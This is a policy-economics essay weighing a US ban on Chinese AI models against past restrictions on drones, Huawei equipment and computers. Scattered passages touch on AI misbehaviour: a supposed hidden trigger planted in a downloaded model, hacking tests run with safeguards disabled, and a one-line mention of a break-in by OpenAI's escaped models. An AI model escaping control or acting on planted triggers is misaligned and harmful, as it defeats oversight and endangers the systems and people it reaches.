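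### The Interior Department grounds its drones

DJI, based in Shenzhen, is the world's largest drone maker and accounts for more than half of US drone sales. On 30 October 2019 the Department of the Interior, which manages about 500 million acres of federal land, grounded its 810 drones except for emergencies. DJI made 15 percent of them, according to Fortune (2019), but all 810 contained Chinese parts, according to the trade news site DroneDJ.

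The department formalized the grounding in January 2020, and a spokesperson said that the technology must not compromise national security (Department of the Interior's *Secretary Bernhardt Signs Order Grounding Interior's Drone Fleet for Non-Emergency Operations*, 2020). Emails obtained by Al Jazeera show that someone acting on the secretary's behalf had asked for advice about the grounding's drawbacks at least 12 days before the first order (Al Jazeera's *Revealed*).

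GAO's *Federal Lands* (2024) has the best record of what followed the grounding. It counts flights by the department's four biggest drone users: the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and the US Geological Survey. Fiscal year 2020 began in October 2019, so it almost coincides with the grounding.

| Fiscal year | Flights by the four bureaus | Average price the department paid per drone (2023 dollars) |
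|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7,882 | $3,678 |
| 2019 | 8,741 | $2,768 |
| 2020 | 2,392 | $2,037 |
| 2021 | 2,760 | no purchases |
| 2022 | 3,530 | $14,201 |
| 2023 | 3,655 | $15,113 |

Flights fell by 73 percent in the first year. The pandemic probably explains some of the drop, and GAO cautions that other factors affected the numbers. But in the year after the department let the bureaus fly their old drones again in October 2022, they made only 42 percent as many flights as in 2019. Drones last about three to five years, so much of the fleet had aged while grounded, and the department still could not buy Chinese replacements.

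The average price of a new drone rose almost sixfold, but this overstates the cost of avoiding Chinese products. The department bought few drones in 2022 and 2023, and they may have been more capable models. In a closer comparison from GAO, a Chinese-made drone equipped to start controlled fires cost about $52,000 in 2019, and a similar one that met all but one of the new requirements cost about $86,000 in 2024. General inflation accounts for some of that 65 percent increase.

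Early American and allied models also performed worse. Some crashed during tests because of propeller faults, although officials had found more reliable models by early 2024. Deliveries were slow too. The Park Service ordered firefighting drones in March 2024 but did not expect them until October, probably too late for that year's fires.

The bureaus cancelled or reduced many kinds of work. The Park Service could not survey the world's most endangered species of sea turtle. At a wildlife refuge in Wisconsin, two employees spent three months on foot checking the habitat of a rare butterfly, and an official said drones would have covered nine times the area. The Geological Survey dropped a study of a cliff at Harpers Ferry because only a drone could photograph all of it.

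Firefighting was formally exempt but was harmed as well. Crews start controlled fires to burn off dry vegetation before a wildfire can reach it, and drones can start these fires by dropping small incendiaries. An internal memo from 2020 said that the department had not bought 17 such systems and had either used crewed aircraft or not carried out the burns. The memo said that refusing the purchase "directly transfers risk to firefighters", according to DroneXL (2020), a trade site. A helicopter doing the same job carries three people close to the ground, sometimes in smoke.

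Congress later exempted firefighting and search and rescue from a wider federal ban on Chinese drones, so the Interior Department can buy cheaper Chinese models for those purposes. An official told GAO that the department has been reluctant to do so because a future law might forbid their use. Some Geological Survey offices hesitated to invest in any expensive drones because they feared having to shut the programme down again. The threat of a ban can therefore discourage purchases that the law still allows.

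### States that banned drones already in use

Florida went further than the department and stopped its police from using their Chinese drones. Legislators set aside $25 million for replacements but refused to let police forces fly the old ones until they wore out, according to *Compromised Air Space*, an article in a police magazine. Arkansas gave its police until 2027 to phase theirs out.

The replacement money bought few drones. The Broward County sheriff's office grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000, or about $4,800 each, and replaced them with only three approved ones (DroneXL (2025)). The state paid up to $25,000 per replacement, and the town of Port Richey paid exactly that for each drone it bought from the American maker Skydio. Tom Wright, a state senator, said that American manufacturers had doubled their prices within months. If he is right, part of the public money became extra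 profit for a few approved suppliers. Port Richey's bill is consistent with this, since sellers have little reason to charge less than a grant will cover, but one town's purchase is weak evidence. DroneXL's coverage also strongly favours drone users.

### The federal restriction of December 2025

Every drone contains a radio, and new radio equipment needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can sell it in the United States. In December 2025 the FCC used this power to refuse authorisation to all new models of foreign-made drones and their critical parts. Shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already approved, and owners could keep flying them.

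The rule covered every foreign country, but the FCC soon added exemptions. The agency allows drones that the military has cleared for its own purchases, drones with at least 65 percent American components by value, and foreign drones whose makers have special approval after promising to move production to the United States. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended the first two exemptions to January 2028 and removed the end date from the special approvals. Companies in friendly countries can therefore gain from this ban, as Ericsson and Nokia probably did from the removal of Huawei.

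On the same day, the FCC proposed a harsher rule. The rule would stop imports and sales of foreign drones that the FCC considers military-grade, even models it approved years ago (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The category includes drones with thermal cameras, which police use to find missing people, and larger spraying drones, which farmers use on crops. Federal agencies would be exempt, and owners could keep drones they had already bought. DJI had sued over the original restriction in February (*US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones*, 2026).

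Companies had already begun to get around the rules. In July the FCC considered banning several firms that it suspected of selling DJI products under their own brands (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). It also moved to cancel its approval of drones from Odyssey Robot, which it accused of falsely claiming that they were made in the United States.

### Prices and American makers since the restriction

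Chinese drones remained much cheaper in 2026. Diaz (2026), in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*, reported for the public broadcaster NPR that costs were rising for police forces. Jon Beal, the head of a police drone association, told NPR that DJI sold a drone with a very good thermal camera for under $10,000. American drones usually cost $20,000 to $50,000 and had shorter flight times and weaker cameras. *U.S. Curb on Chinese Drones Hurts American Users* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, repeats these figures to argue against the restrictions. The figures roughly agree with GAO's, but they cover too few models to form a proper price index.

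The same article cites an American farming site's report that sales of new spraying drones fell by 60 percent in 2025. Most of that year came before the FCC's restriction, and the site mainly attributed the drop to customs officers holding up DJI's shipments. The article also describes a Homeland Security test in Manhattan, where tall buildings interfered with radio signals. Three drones could not fly reliably, while two DJI models flew normally.

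The best evidence that the restriction helped American industry is the FCC's statement that over $4 billion was invested in American drone and related companies in the following seven months. The FCC says this investment led to new factory space and thousands of jobs. But it was defending its own policy, and it did not separate the restriction's effect from that of growing military demand for drones. Investment also comes before production, so better evidence would be American drones that match DJI's in price and performance. As of October 2026, police were still waiting for such drones.

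### The danger and the public evidence

The case against Huawei is about what its equipment would let China do in a crisis. Network equipment carries calls and data, and its maker usually supplies software updates for years, so a hostile government might use the maker to spy on a network or shut it down. A clean record does not rule out this future risk. Huawei and ZTE deny that their equipment is dangerous, and the US government has published little technical evidence that it is.

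Removing the equipment also left hackers other ways into American phone networks. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into several of the largest US phone companies, including AT&T and Verizon, which did not run their mobile networks on Huawei equipment. The break-ins do not make the removal pointless, because a manufacturer's own access would be harder to detect than a hacker's. But they suggest that better security in every network would have been worth at least some of the $4.98 billion.

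The government says it worries that foreign drones could be used for surveillance, data theft, attacks and disruption, and that the American drone industry is weak (Unmanned Systems Technology, *FCC Restricts Foreign Drones & Components to Bolster Airspace Sovereignty*, 2025). ABC News reported that officials also accuse DJI of helping Chinese police watch the Uyghur minority and of having links to the Chinese military. The accusation about the Uyghurs is a moral reason not to buy from DJI, whether or not its drones pose a security risk in the United States.

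Bode (2026), a critic of the restriction who writes for Techdirt, argues that the government has offered no hard evidence of a security risk. The Interior Department's 2021 review concluded that its safeguards were sufficient, since most of its drones flew over remote land that anyone could visit. Science and Technology Daily reported that a review by OnDefend, an American security company, found no hidden access and no data leaving the country, but did not say who had paid for the review. This evidence suggests that the danger depends on where a drone flies, which the department did not take into account in its blanket order. It does not settle whether a drone inspecting a power station or a military base poses a security risk.

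### Why late removal costs more

Delaying a ban adds to its cost. Suppose a Chinese radio unit costs a carrier $60,000, an equally good European one costs $80,000, and each lasts ten years. The Chinese unit then costs $6,000 a year and the European one $8,000. If the government bans Chinese units before the carrier buys any, the ban costs the carrier $2,000 a year per unit, or $10,000 over five years.

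If the carrier instead buys the Chinese unit and the government orders it out after five years, the carrier loses five years of use, worth $30,000, and pays another $30,000 for crews to do the unplanned work. The total is $60,000, six times the cost of the early ban. From then on, the carrier pays for European equipment in both cases.

An early ban costs money even if the danger turns out to be small. If the chance of an eventual removal order is p, waiting costs the carrier an average of p × $60,000, while acting early costs a certain $10,000. Acting early is cheaper if p is more than one in six, and it also avoids five years of risk. Because that threshold is low, the 2012 warning probably justified a rule against new purchases by carriers, especially since they went on to buy more equipment that taxpayers later paid to remove.

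Governments can also ban new purchases and let existing equipment wear out. In the example, this costs nothing extra until the tenth year, but the danger lasts five years longer than under a removal order. Florida's police asked for this approach but did not get it.

Carriers could buy an equally good substitute, as the example assumes, but drone users could not. An early ban on DJI would therefore have left many police forces and farmers with worse drones or none. It might also have encouraged American companies to build better drones, but nobody can say how soon.

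### How far the comparison fits AI models

The chairmen argue that AI models will be even harder to remove than hardware, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The drone cases support this argument. If the FCC has trouble spotting relabelled DJI drones, which are physical objects that need its approval, a regulator will have more trouble spotting a relabelled file. Anysphere's Composer 2 showed how easily a model's origin can go unnoticed. Federal agencies also struggle to trace ordinary network equipment through their suppliers.

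Once someone has found where a model is used, replacing it is much cheaper than replacing a phone network. The weights cost nothing to download, and no crew has to climb a mast. A company loses mainly the work it did to adapt and test the old model. DoorDash, for example, expected to replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately. Developers also release better models so often that many companies would soon switch anyway, which limits the loss, just as equipment that lasted one year in the radio example could never waste more than a year's use. The financial argument for acting early is therefore weaker for models than for radios, except where a company has built a model deep into a larger system.

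The government also has less control over where a model goes. The FCC can refuse to authorise a drone, and customs officers can hold it at a port, but no agency has to approve a download. Foreign hackers would still have the model after a ban, whereas a carrier that removes a Huawei radio ends whatever access Huawei had through it.

Unlike a radio, a downloaded model takes no updates from its maker, so the developer could trigger any hidden behaviour only by getting the right input to the model. This is possible where outsiders can send the model text, as they can with a customer-service assistant. The Interior Department's experience suggests assessing this risk separately for each use, with stricter rules for a power grid's control room than for a holiday rental company.

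In a ban on foreign AI models, users' alternatives would matter as much as the danger. Carriers could replace Huawei equipment with products from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, whereas police forces had to pay more for weaker drones. Companies that can afford American closed models are more like the carriers, while those that need cheap models they can run on their own machines are more like the police, because the best American open-weight models trail the Chinese ones. Developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, could fill part of the gap, in which case a ban meant to help American AI would also help a European company.

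## What the cases suggest for prices, capability and rivals if foreign AI models are banned

The earlier restrictions differed in how far the protected industry was behind the world frontier, how many domestic firms competed in it, whether its engineers could still learn from abroad, and how much the restriction cost downstream users.

| Restriction | Distance from the frontier | Domestic rivals | Access to foreign ideas | Cost to downstream users |
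|---|---|---|---|---|
| French blockade of British yarn, 1806–15 | Far behind Britain | Many mills, with new ones entering | British engineers, copied machines | Yarn at two to three times its earlier London price, partly because raw cotton cost more |
| Japanese computer controls, about 1960–76 | About ten years behind at first, level in hardware by the late 1970s | Six main makers, plus IBM's local factories | Licensed American patents and designs | No sign of a severe shortage, but no estimate |
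| Brazil's computer reserve, 1977–92 | Three to five years behind | Hundreds of small firms | Copied designs, few licences | 20 to 33 percent of spending on legal machines |
| US–Japan memory-chip agreement, 1986–96 | Behind on cost and defects | Two independent makers | Open | About $1.2 billion, by a rough estimate |
| US duty on Japanese screens, 1991–93 | Two or three generations behind in production | One small maker of active-matrix screens | Open | A duty of over 62 percent, which laptop makers escaped by moving assembly abroad |
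| US duties on Japanese supercomputers, 1997–2001 | Behind on price and performance | One maker | Open | Slower climate models, but no estimate in money |
| South Korea's online banking rules, 1999–2020 | Ahead of weak export browsers at first, behind ordinary browsers later | Several vendors, chosen by the banks | Open | Insecure software on almost every computer |
| China's exclusion of Google and ChatGPT, since 2010 | Behind in chatbots at first, close now | One search company, many AI developers | Papers and model weights, but not Google | Inventions about 8 percent less valuable |
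| US removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment, 2012–26 | No large American maker | None | Open | $4.98 billion, mostly public money |
| US limits on DJI drones, since 2019 | Behind on price and performance | A few approved makers | Open | $20,000 to $50,000 for a police drone, against under $10,000 |

Japan's computer makers and China's AI developers came closest to the frontier, and both had strong competition at home and access to foreign work. Brazil had domestic competition but a small market and little foreign technology. The American measures sheltered only a few producers, and sometimes none. Ten cases are too few to show which condition mattered most, especially since favourable conditions tended to occur together.

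American developers of open-weight models start behind their Chinese rivals and could face several domestic competitors. Their access to foreign ideas would depend on whether a ban covered downloads as well as purchases. The cost to users is easier to estimate, because researchers can see prices and usage for hundreds of models on one marketplace.

### What users pay for open and closed models

That marketplace is OpenRouter, which software developers use to send requests to models from many companies. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) analysed its data from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens and earned about 96 percent of the revenue. They cost about six times as much per token as open models, which scored about 90 percent as high on a test of graduate-level science questions.

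Nagle and Yue attribute the price gap mainly to competition between hosts. Only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5, then a leading closed model. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, so none of them could charge much more than the cost of running it.

Nagle and Yue then looked for users who chose a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Moving these users to the open models would have saved them $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market, so Nagle and Yue applied the typical saving, about 70 percent, to an estimated $35.1 billion in worldwide spending and got a saving of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size and the saving gave a range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

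The $25 billion is money that users could have saved but did not, so it is not the cost of a ban. Nagle and Yue came closer to that cost when they calculated the effect of moving everyone from open models to closed ones, which valued the open models then in use at $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. That range covers open models from every country, so a ban on Chinese models alone would have cost less in 2025.

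Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 7.5 trillion tokens in January 2026 to 58 trillion in July. Traffic to closed models from the four leading American developers nearly tripled, but their share fell from 62 to 23 percent because all other traffic grew about 16-fold. Chinese models overtook American ones on the platform in June and later passed 60 percent, according to a news report quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026). The 2025 estimate of what a ban would cost is therefore probably much too low now, and nobody has published a new one.

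OpenRouter's customers are developers who shop around, and other American businesses use open models less. Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, found that 6.1 percent of its customers that buy AI paid for a platform serving open models in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January, Fortune (2026) reported. The figures exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Among American companies that pay for open models, 89 percent of the spending goes to Chinese ones, according to the investment firm Menlo Ventures, as cited by the Chinese technology commentator 数码前卫派 (2026) in *美国初创公司为啥宁愿联名反对禁令也要用中国AI模型？*.

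Startups seem to depend on open-weight models more than large companies do. Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of those who answered used these models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council. The survey counted models from all countries, and Y Combinator cited it while campaigning against a ban.

Economists disagree about why so many users pay more for closed models. Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organisations do not need to pay six times as much for a small gain in performance. Taboga replies, in effect, that customers are buying a service. A bank needs a supplier that guarantees uptime, handles data as the law requires and accepts liability, none of which comes with model weights alone. Many companies have also built their software around one developer's tools.

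Taboga's explanation matters for a ban because users who care little about price are easy to overcharge. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, found that a model priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But better models tend to be more expensive and more popular, which hides part of the effect of price. If demand is that insensitive to price, a ban would stop few people from using AI, and most of what users lost would go to the remaining sellers as rent.

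### Not every Chinese model is a bargain

DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI charged $60 for its closest rival. In July 2026, Moonshot charged $15 for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on the same tests. The independent tester Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of evaluations on K3, 29 percent less than on GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also produced its answers less than half as fast. Taboga concluded that K3 had "no clear economic advantage" over the leading closed models.

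DSHR's Blog reports another test in which K3 did a job for $11.99 that cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This result conflicts less with Taboga's comparison than it appears to, because Fable 5 was the most expensive model there too.

Nvidia's shares fell 17.0 percent in the days when markets reacted to R1, but 4.6 percent around K3's release. The largest falls after K3 were at two other Chinese developers, Zhipu (35.1 percent) and MiniMax (17.1 percent). Taboga interprets this to mean that R1 made investors doubt how many chips AI would need, while they saw K3 as adding one more supplier at existing prices.

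If so, the closest competitors of Chinese models may be other Chinese models, and banning them all would bring American developers less business than the price gap suggests. But both releases came during earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed war between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not claim that the models caused the falls.

### What a firm would pay to switch

The evaluation costs reflect both the price of a token and the number of tokens a model uses, so they can be used to estimate roughly what replacing a model would cost a firm. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on a Chinese model, and adapting and retesting its software for a new one costs $60,000. The table applies the July 2026 costs from Taboga's comparison to this firm.

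| Chinese model | American replacement | New yearly bill | Extra cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $141,000 | $101,000 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | $231,000 | $191,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $483,000 | $443,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | Grok 4.5 | $90,000 | $50,000 |

GLM-5.2 is a cheap open-weight model from Zhipu, and Grok 4.5 is a cheap closed model from xAI. A firm that can accept Grok in place of GLM recovers the cost of switching after six years if prices stay the same. A firm that needs a stronger model pays almost five times its old bill, though it gets better performance for the money.

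The last row probably understates the loss. Grok was already slightly cheaper than GLM-5.2 before any ban, so a firm that chose GLM-5.2 presumably had another reason, such as keeping data on its own machines or adapting the model by further training, neither of which is possible with Grok. The makers of cheap American models could also raise their prices once the Chinese ones were banned.

Some firms' moves to Chinese and other open models suggest how much they have at stake. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and reportedly saved several million dollars. The telecoms company AT&T uses open models, some of them Chinese, for about 25 percent of its AI work and expects to reach 80 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*. Most corporate work does not need the strongest model, according to Axios' *AI race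 splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), so companies can use the expensive ones only for hard problems.

### Applying the lag formula

Under the formula from the Brazilian case, a supplier that lags L years charges about g^L times the world price, where g is the factor by which prices fall each year. American closed models are the most capable, so for users who need the strongest model, L is zero and the formula gives the world price. These users would lose little from a ban except some competitive pressure on price.

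The leading American models clearly outperformed K3 in tests of hacking ability. British and American government testers gave K3 a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary customers.

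The formula matters more for firms that have to run a model themselves. They would have to use American or European open-weight models, and the best American ones trail the Chinese ones. Nobody has measured how many years they are behind, but lags in AI are short. Nagle and Yue found that open models matched the best closed ones on the science test after an average of 27 weeks in early 2024 and 13 weeks in early 2025.

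Suppose that American open-weight models are six months behind foreign ones. If the price of a given level of performance falls fourfold each year, firms that had to use them would pay twice the world price (4^0.5). If it falls tenfold, they would pay about 3.2 times the world price. With a one-year lag, they would pay four or ten times the world price. Brazilian computer buyers paid only about 1.8 times the world price despite a three-year lag, because computer prices fell much more slowly.

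A country can also have the most capable models while other countries offer lower prices for the same performance. If a closed model costs six times as much as an equally good open one and prices fall tenfold a year, users of the closed model pay what the open one would have cost about nine months earlier. A US ban could therefore leave buyers of cheap models worse off even if the United States had the world's best models.

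### Does protection help leaders or laggards?

The best general evidence on capability comes from trade in ordinary goods. *Import Competition and Quality Upgrading* (Mary Amiti and Amit Khandelwal, 2013) studied exports to the United States from 56 countries in about 10,000 product categories. Price alone is a poor guide to quality, so the paper also used market share. If two countries' shirts cost the same, it counted the one that sold more as better.

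They then asked how a country's own import tariffs affected later improvements in its exports. In simplified form, their equation is:

quality growth = α + β₁P + β₂T + β₃(P × T) + error

P is how close a country's product is to the best in the world, T is the country's tariff on competing imports, and α accounts for differences between countries and products. The effect of a higher tariff on a product's improvement is β₂ + β₃P. Amiti and Khandelwal found that β₂ was positive and β₃ negative, so higher tariffs were associated with faster improvement in products far from the world's best and slower improvement in products close to it.

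The usual explanation is that a leader with a foreign rival close behind has to improve to keep its customers. A producer far behind may give up when imports arrive, because even a large improvement would not win customers.

The implication for AI depends on whether open and closed models count as one product. If they do, the United States is the leader, and a ban would remove a reason for American producers to improve. If open-weight models are a separate product, American producers are behind, and protection might help. The two are partial substitutes. Lindy and AT&T have replaced closed models with open ones, but a hospital that must keep its data on its own computers cannot use most closed services. The study also covered tariffs, which raise the price of imports, so it is weaker evidence about a total ban.

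Recent releases fit the idea that competition pushes the leading American AI companies. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on Artificial Analysis' index, and Google released a fast, efficient new model. OpenAI and Nvidia published open-weight models in the second half of 2025, after R1's release. Companies plan such releases months ahead, so Chinese competition probably affected the timing more than the models themselves.

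### The hope for new American open models

Supporters of a ban can point to several American companies that would welcome the banned models' customers. Poolside, a developer valued at $12 billion, recently refocused entirely on open models. Its co-founder Eiso Kant objects to a world that depends on three closed developers or on Chinese ones, according to Newcomer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also names Reflection, another startup, but notes that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

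American developers of open-weight models would gain less money from a ban than users would lose. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so a developer whose licence allows free use earns nothing when another company sells access to the model. Hosts would collect much of the extra spending. Brazil's computer makers and Japan's chip makers, by contrast, sold the protected products themselves. American developers could charge for large-scale use through their licences, but that would make open models less attractive.

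An opinion article in Fortune (2026) proposes government purchasing and direct commitments from laboratories, instead of a ban, so that strong American open-weight models are released regularly. It calls a ban "a tariff on your own developers". Government purchasing would pay American model developers directly and leave startups free to use Chinese models in the meantime.

Much of the harm from a ban would fall on startups and researchers before any new American models arrived. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nearly 200 companies warned a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. The first claim is probably too strong, since many startups could switch to a cheap American model with some engineering work. The danger is greater for companies whose product is a Chinese model they have trained further, because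 they would have to repeat the training on a different base model.

More than 113,000 models on Hugging Face derive from Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the American Action Forum. That is more than derive from Meta's and Google's models combined. An American laboratory that could no longer download these models would lose free tools and the ability to check other researchers' results that depend on them.

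### Retaliation and lost customers abroad

Brookings warns that a ban may bring retaliation, but nobody has documented a case over AI models. In its technology disputes with Brazil and Japan, the United States aimed its tariffs at other goods, such as orange juice and televisions. China would also have to retaliate in other areas, because it already keeps American chatbots out. It could restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, since it refines roughly 90 percent of the world's supply. Beijing could also stop Chinese developers from releasing the weights of their best models, which would hurt users the ban had not reached.

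A ban would do little direct financial damage to the Chinese developers, since users like Airbnb pay them nothing. They would lose American customers of their paid services but could keep selling everywhere else. Moonshot's total annualized revenue was only about $300 million in June 2026. American companies that sell software abroad would have to pay more for models than their foreign competitors, much as laptop makers in the United States had to pay more for screens.

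Brookings compares AI to electric cars. It argues that high US tariffs, which keep out nearly all Chinese electric cars, have left American buyers with higher prices and less choice while Chinese makers expanded elsewhere. The comparison is weak on that last point because Chinese carmakers had their own reasons to expand abroad, and the closed American market may have been only one more.

Open models may spread differently, because each country that adopts one builds on it. Singapore's national model is based on Qwen, and the United Arab Emirates has also built on Qwen. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argues that most governments and universities cannot afford to build a leading model and will adapt open ones. It warns that shutting down American open-weight development would steer them towards China. A ban on Chinese models alone would not have that effect, but broad rules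 on open weights could.

### The order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the American government restricted foreign access to American models, and the reaction shows how quickly customers can start looking elsewhere. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. The department feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

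Graylin and Rosenwasser call the order the first American export control on an AI model in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026). According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department had reversed the order by the start of July.

Competitors used the opportunity at once. On 13 June Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets almost anyone use it, and advertised access without borders. A day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to keep control of their own systems by using open-weight models.

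Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three foreign announcements as responses to the order. The order can explain the marketing, but not the models, which must have taken far longer than a day to build. Chinese models also overtook American ones on OpenRouter that month, but their share had been rising for over a year. Nobody has shown how many customers Anthropic or its competitors permanently lost.

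The order blocked sales to foreigners, whereas a foreign-model ban blocks purchases from them, so their effects on trade would differ. But an ally that sees Washington do both has more reason to keep a backup supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access to American models and to keep open-weight ones in reserve. They also warn that political pressure could weaken this reserve, since Washington may push allies to give up Chinese weights as well.

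The order also affected Anthropic's own industry. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Under such a rule, many of them would need a licence to do their jobs. Citizens and permanent residents would not, because American export rules treat them as Americans wherever they were born. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore go too far in concluding that the rule locks most engineers out of their own companies' models.

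### Enforcing a ban on files that anyone can copy

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them. At four bits each, a common compressed format, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Brazilian smugglers had to carry each computer across a border, but anyone with K3's weights can copy them for almost nothing and send them over the internet.

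Running the model is much harder than copying it. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least ten of them just to hold its weights. At $27,000 each, the price Chinese buyers agreed to pay, the chips alone cost at least $270,000. Most users of the largest models therefore depend on hosts, which the government can inspect, fine or sue. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

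The government could enforce a ban on large models through the companies that host them and the big companies that use them. Big companies have auditors, lawyers and public reputations, and Brazil's inspectors had no trouble policing such buyers. The administration has also considered publicly pressing American companies to stop using Chinese models, which would need no new law. A ban on small models would be harder to enforce, because many run on a single computer and no host would have a record of their use.

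Relabelled and modified models would cause the most legal trouble. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's escaped models, it used a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Under a ban, the government would have to decide whether this was a Chinese model or an American product. It would also have to classify the 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, and models that an American company trained from scratch on a Chinese model's answers. An investigator could compare a suspect model's weights with the original's, since light further training changes them only slightly. This would not work for a model trained only on another model's answers.

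A ban could therefore remove Chinese models from most American hosting companies and large companies, where officials can see who is running which models. Hobbyists with good computers and criminals abroad could probably ignore it.

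## Whether less foreign competition would mean more spending on AI safety

If the US banned foreign models, American developers and hosting companies would gain part of what American users lost. One argument for a ban is that they could spend this extra profit on safety, such as testing models before release, guarding weights against theft and making it harder for users to get help with crimes. Secure profits would let a developer fund work that attracts no customers, and having fewer rivals would give it less reason to hurry.

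The opposing argument is that a protected company need not spend its extra profits on safety. It could buy more chips, pay its investors or cut prices to beat an American rival. With open-weight models, much of the extra profit would go to the companies that host them, which have little reason to pay for safety research on models they did not train. People outside the leading companies would also lose models that they use to study AI and defend computers.

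A ban could also either weaken or strengthen a developer's reason to rush. Suppose a developer is considering delaying a model by a month for more tests, and there is a 30 percent chance that a rival will use the time to win customers worth $100 million. The expected cost of waiting is $30 million. If a ban removes the foreign rivals and the chance falls to 20 percent, the expected cost falls to $20 million. But a ban also lets the remaining sellers charge more. If the same customers are now worth $160 million, the expected cost is $32 million, and the developer has more reason to rush than before.

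Nobody has measured how AI developers divide extra profit between safety and other uses. Economists have studied the question in older industries, where accidents are easier to count.

### Airline profits and accidents

The economist Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted accidents that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged an aircraft. The airlines averaged about 1.3 of these a year. In simplified form, she estimated this equation:

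expected accidents = D × exp(α + βM + other terms)

D is the number of flights in thousands, and M is the airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Rose used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profit. The other terms cover conditions such as flight length and the airline's experience.

Rose estimated β at −0.969, so a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in her data, was associated with about 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that was a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. Accident risk was also falling by about 7 percent a year over the whole period, so a large rise in profit was associated with roughly the same reduction as one year of the general decline.

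This estimate is only just statistically significant. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, so it does not simply reflect good managers making some airlines both profitable and safe. The effect also seemed to depend on airline size: a one-point rise in margin went with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents at the smallest airlines, but had no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that big airlines may find it easier to raise money for safety, or that inspectors may watch them more closely.

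American airlines also faced much more competition after 1978, when the federal government stopped controlling their fares and routes and keeping out most newcomers. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the change. According to the Cato Institute, which favours free markets, fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year under regulation and 3.8 afterwards. Better technology probably explains much of that fall, so the figures do not show that competition made flying safer, but they are evidence against the fear that it made flying more dangerous. However, the government kept its safety rules and inspectors when it freed fares, whereas AI developers still work largely under policies they wrote themselves.

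A later study complicates the link between profit and safety. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when profits were far above or far below their goal, BYU News reported. Each 10 percent deviation in either direction was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. If he is right, managers are most likely to let safety slip when they are close to a target, and a company that earns a rent can still have targets to meet.

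### Injuries in factories that faced Chinese imports

McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, tested the effect of foreign competition more directly, using injury records from individual American factories and the growth of Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007. To separate the effect of imports from that of American demand, they used changes in imports caused by China's growing ability to supply goods and by a change in American tariff policy. Injury risk rose by 13 percent at the smallest factories, which harmed workers as much as a wage cut of 1 to 2 percent.

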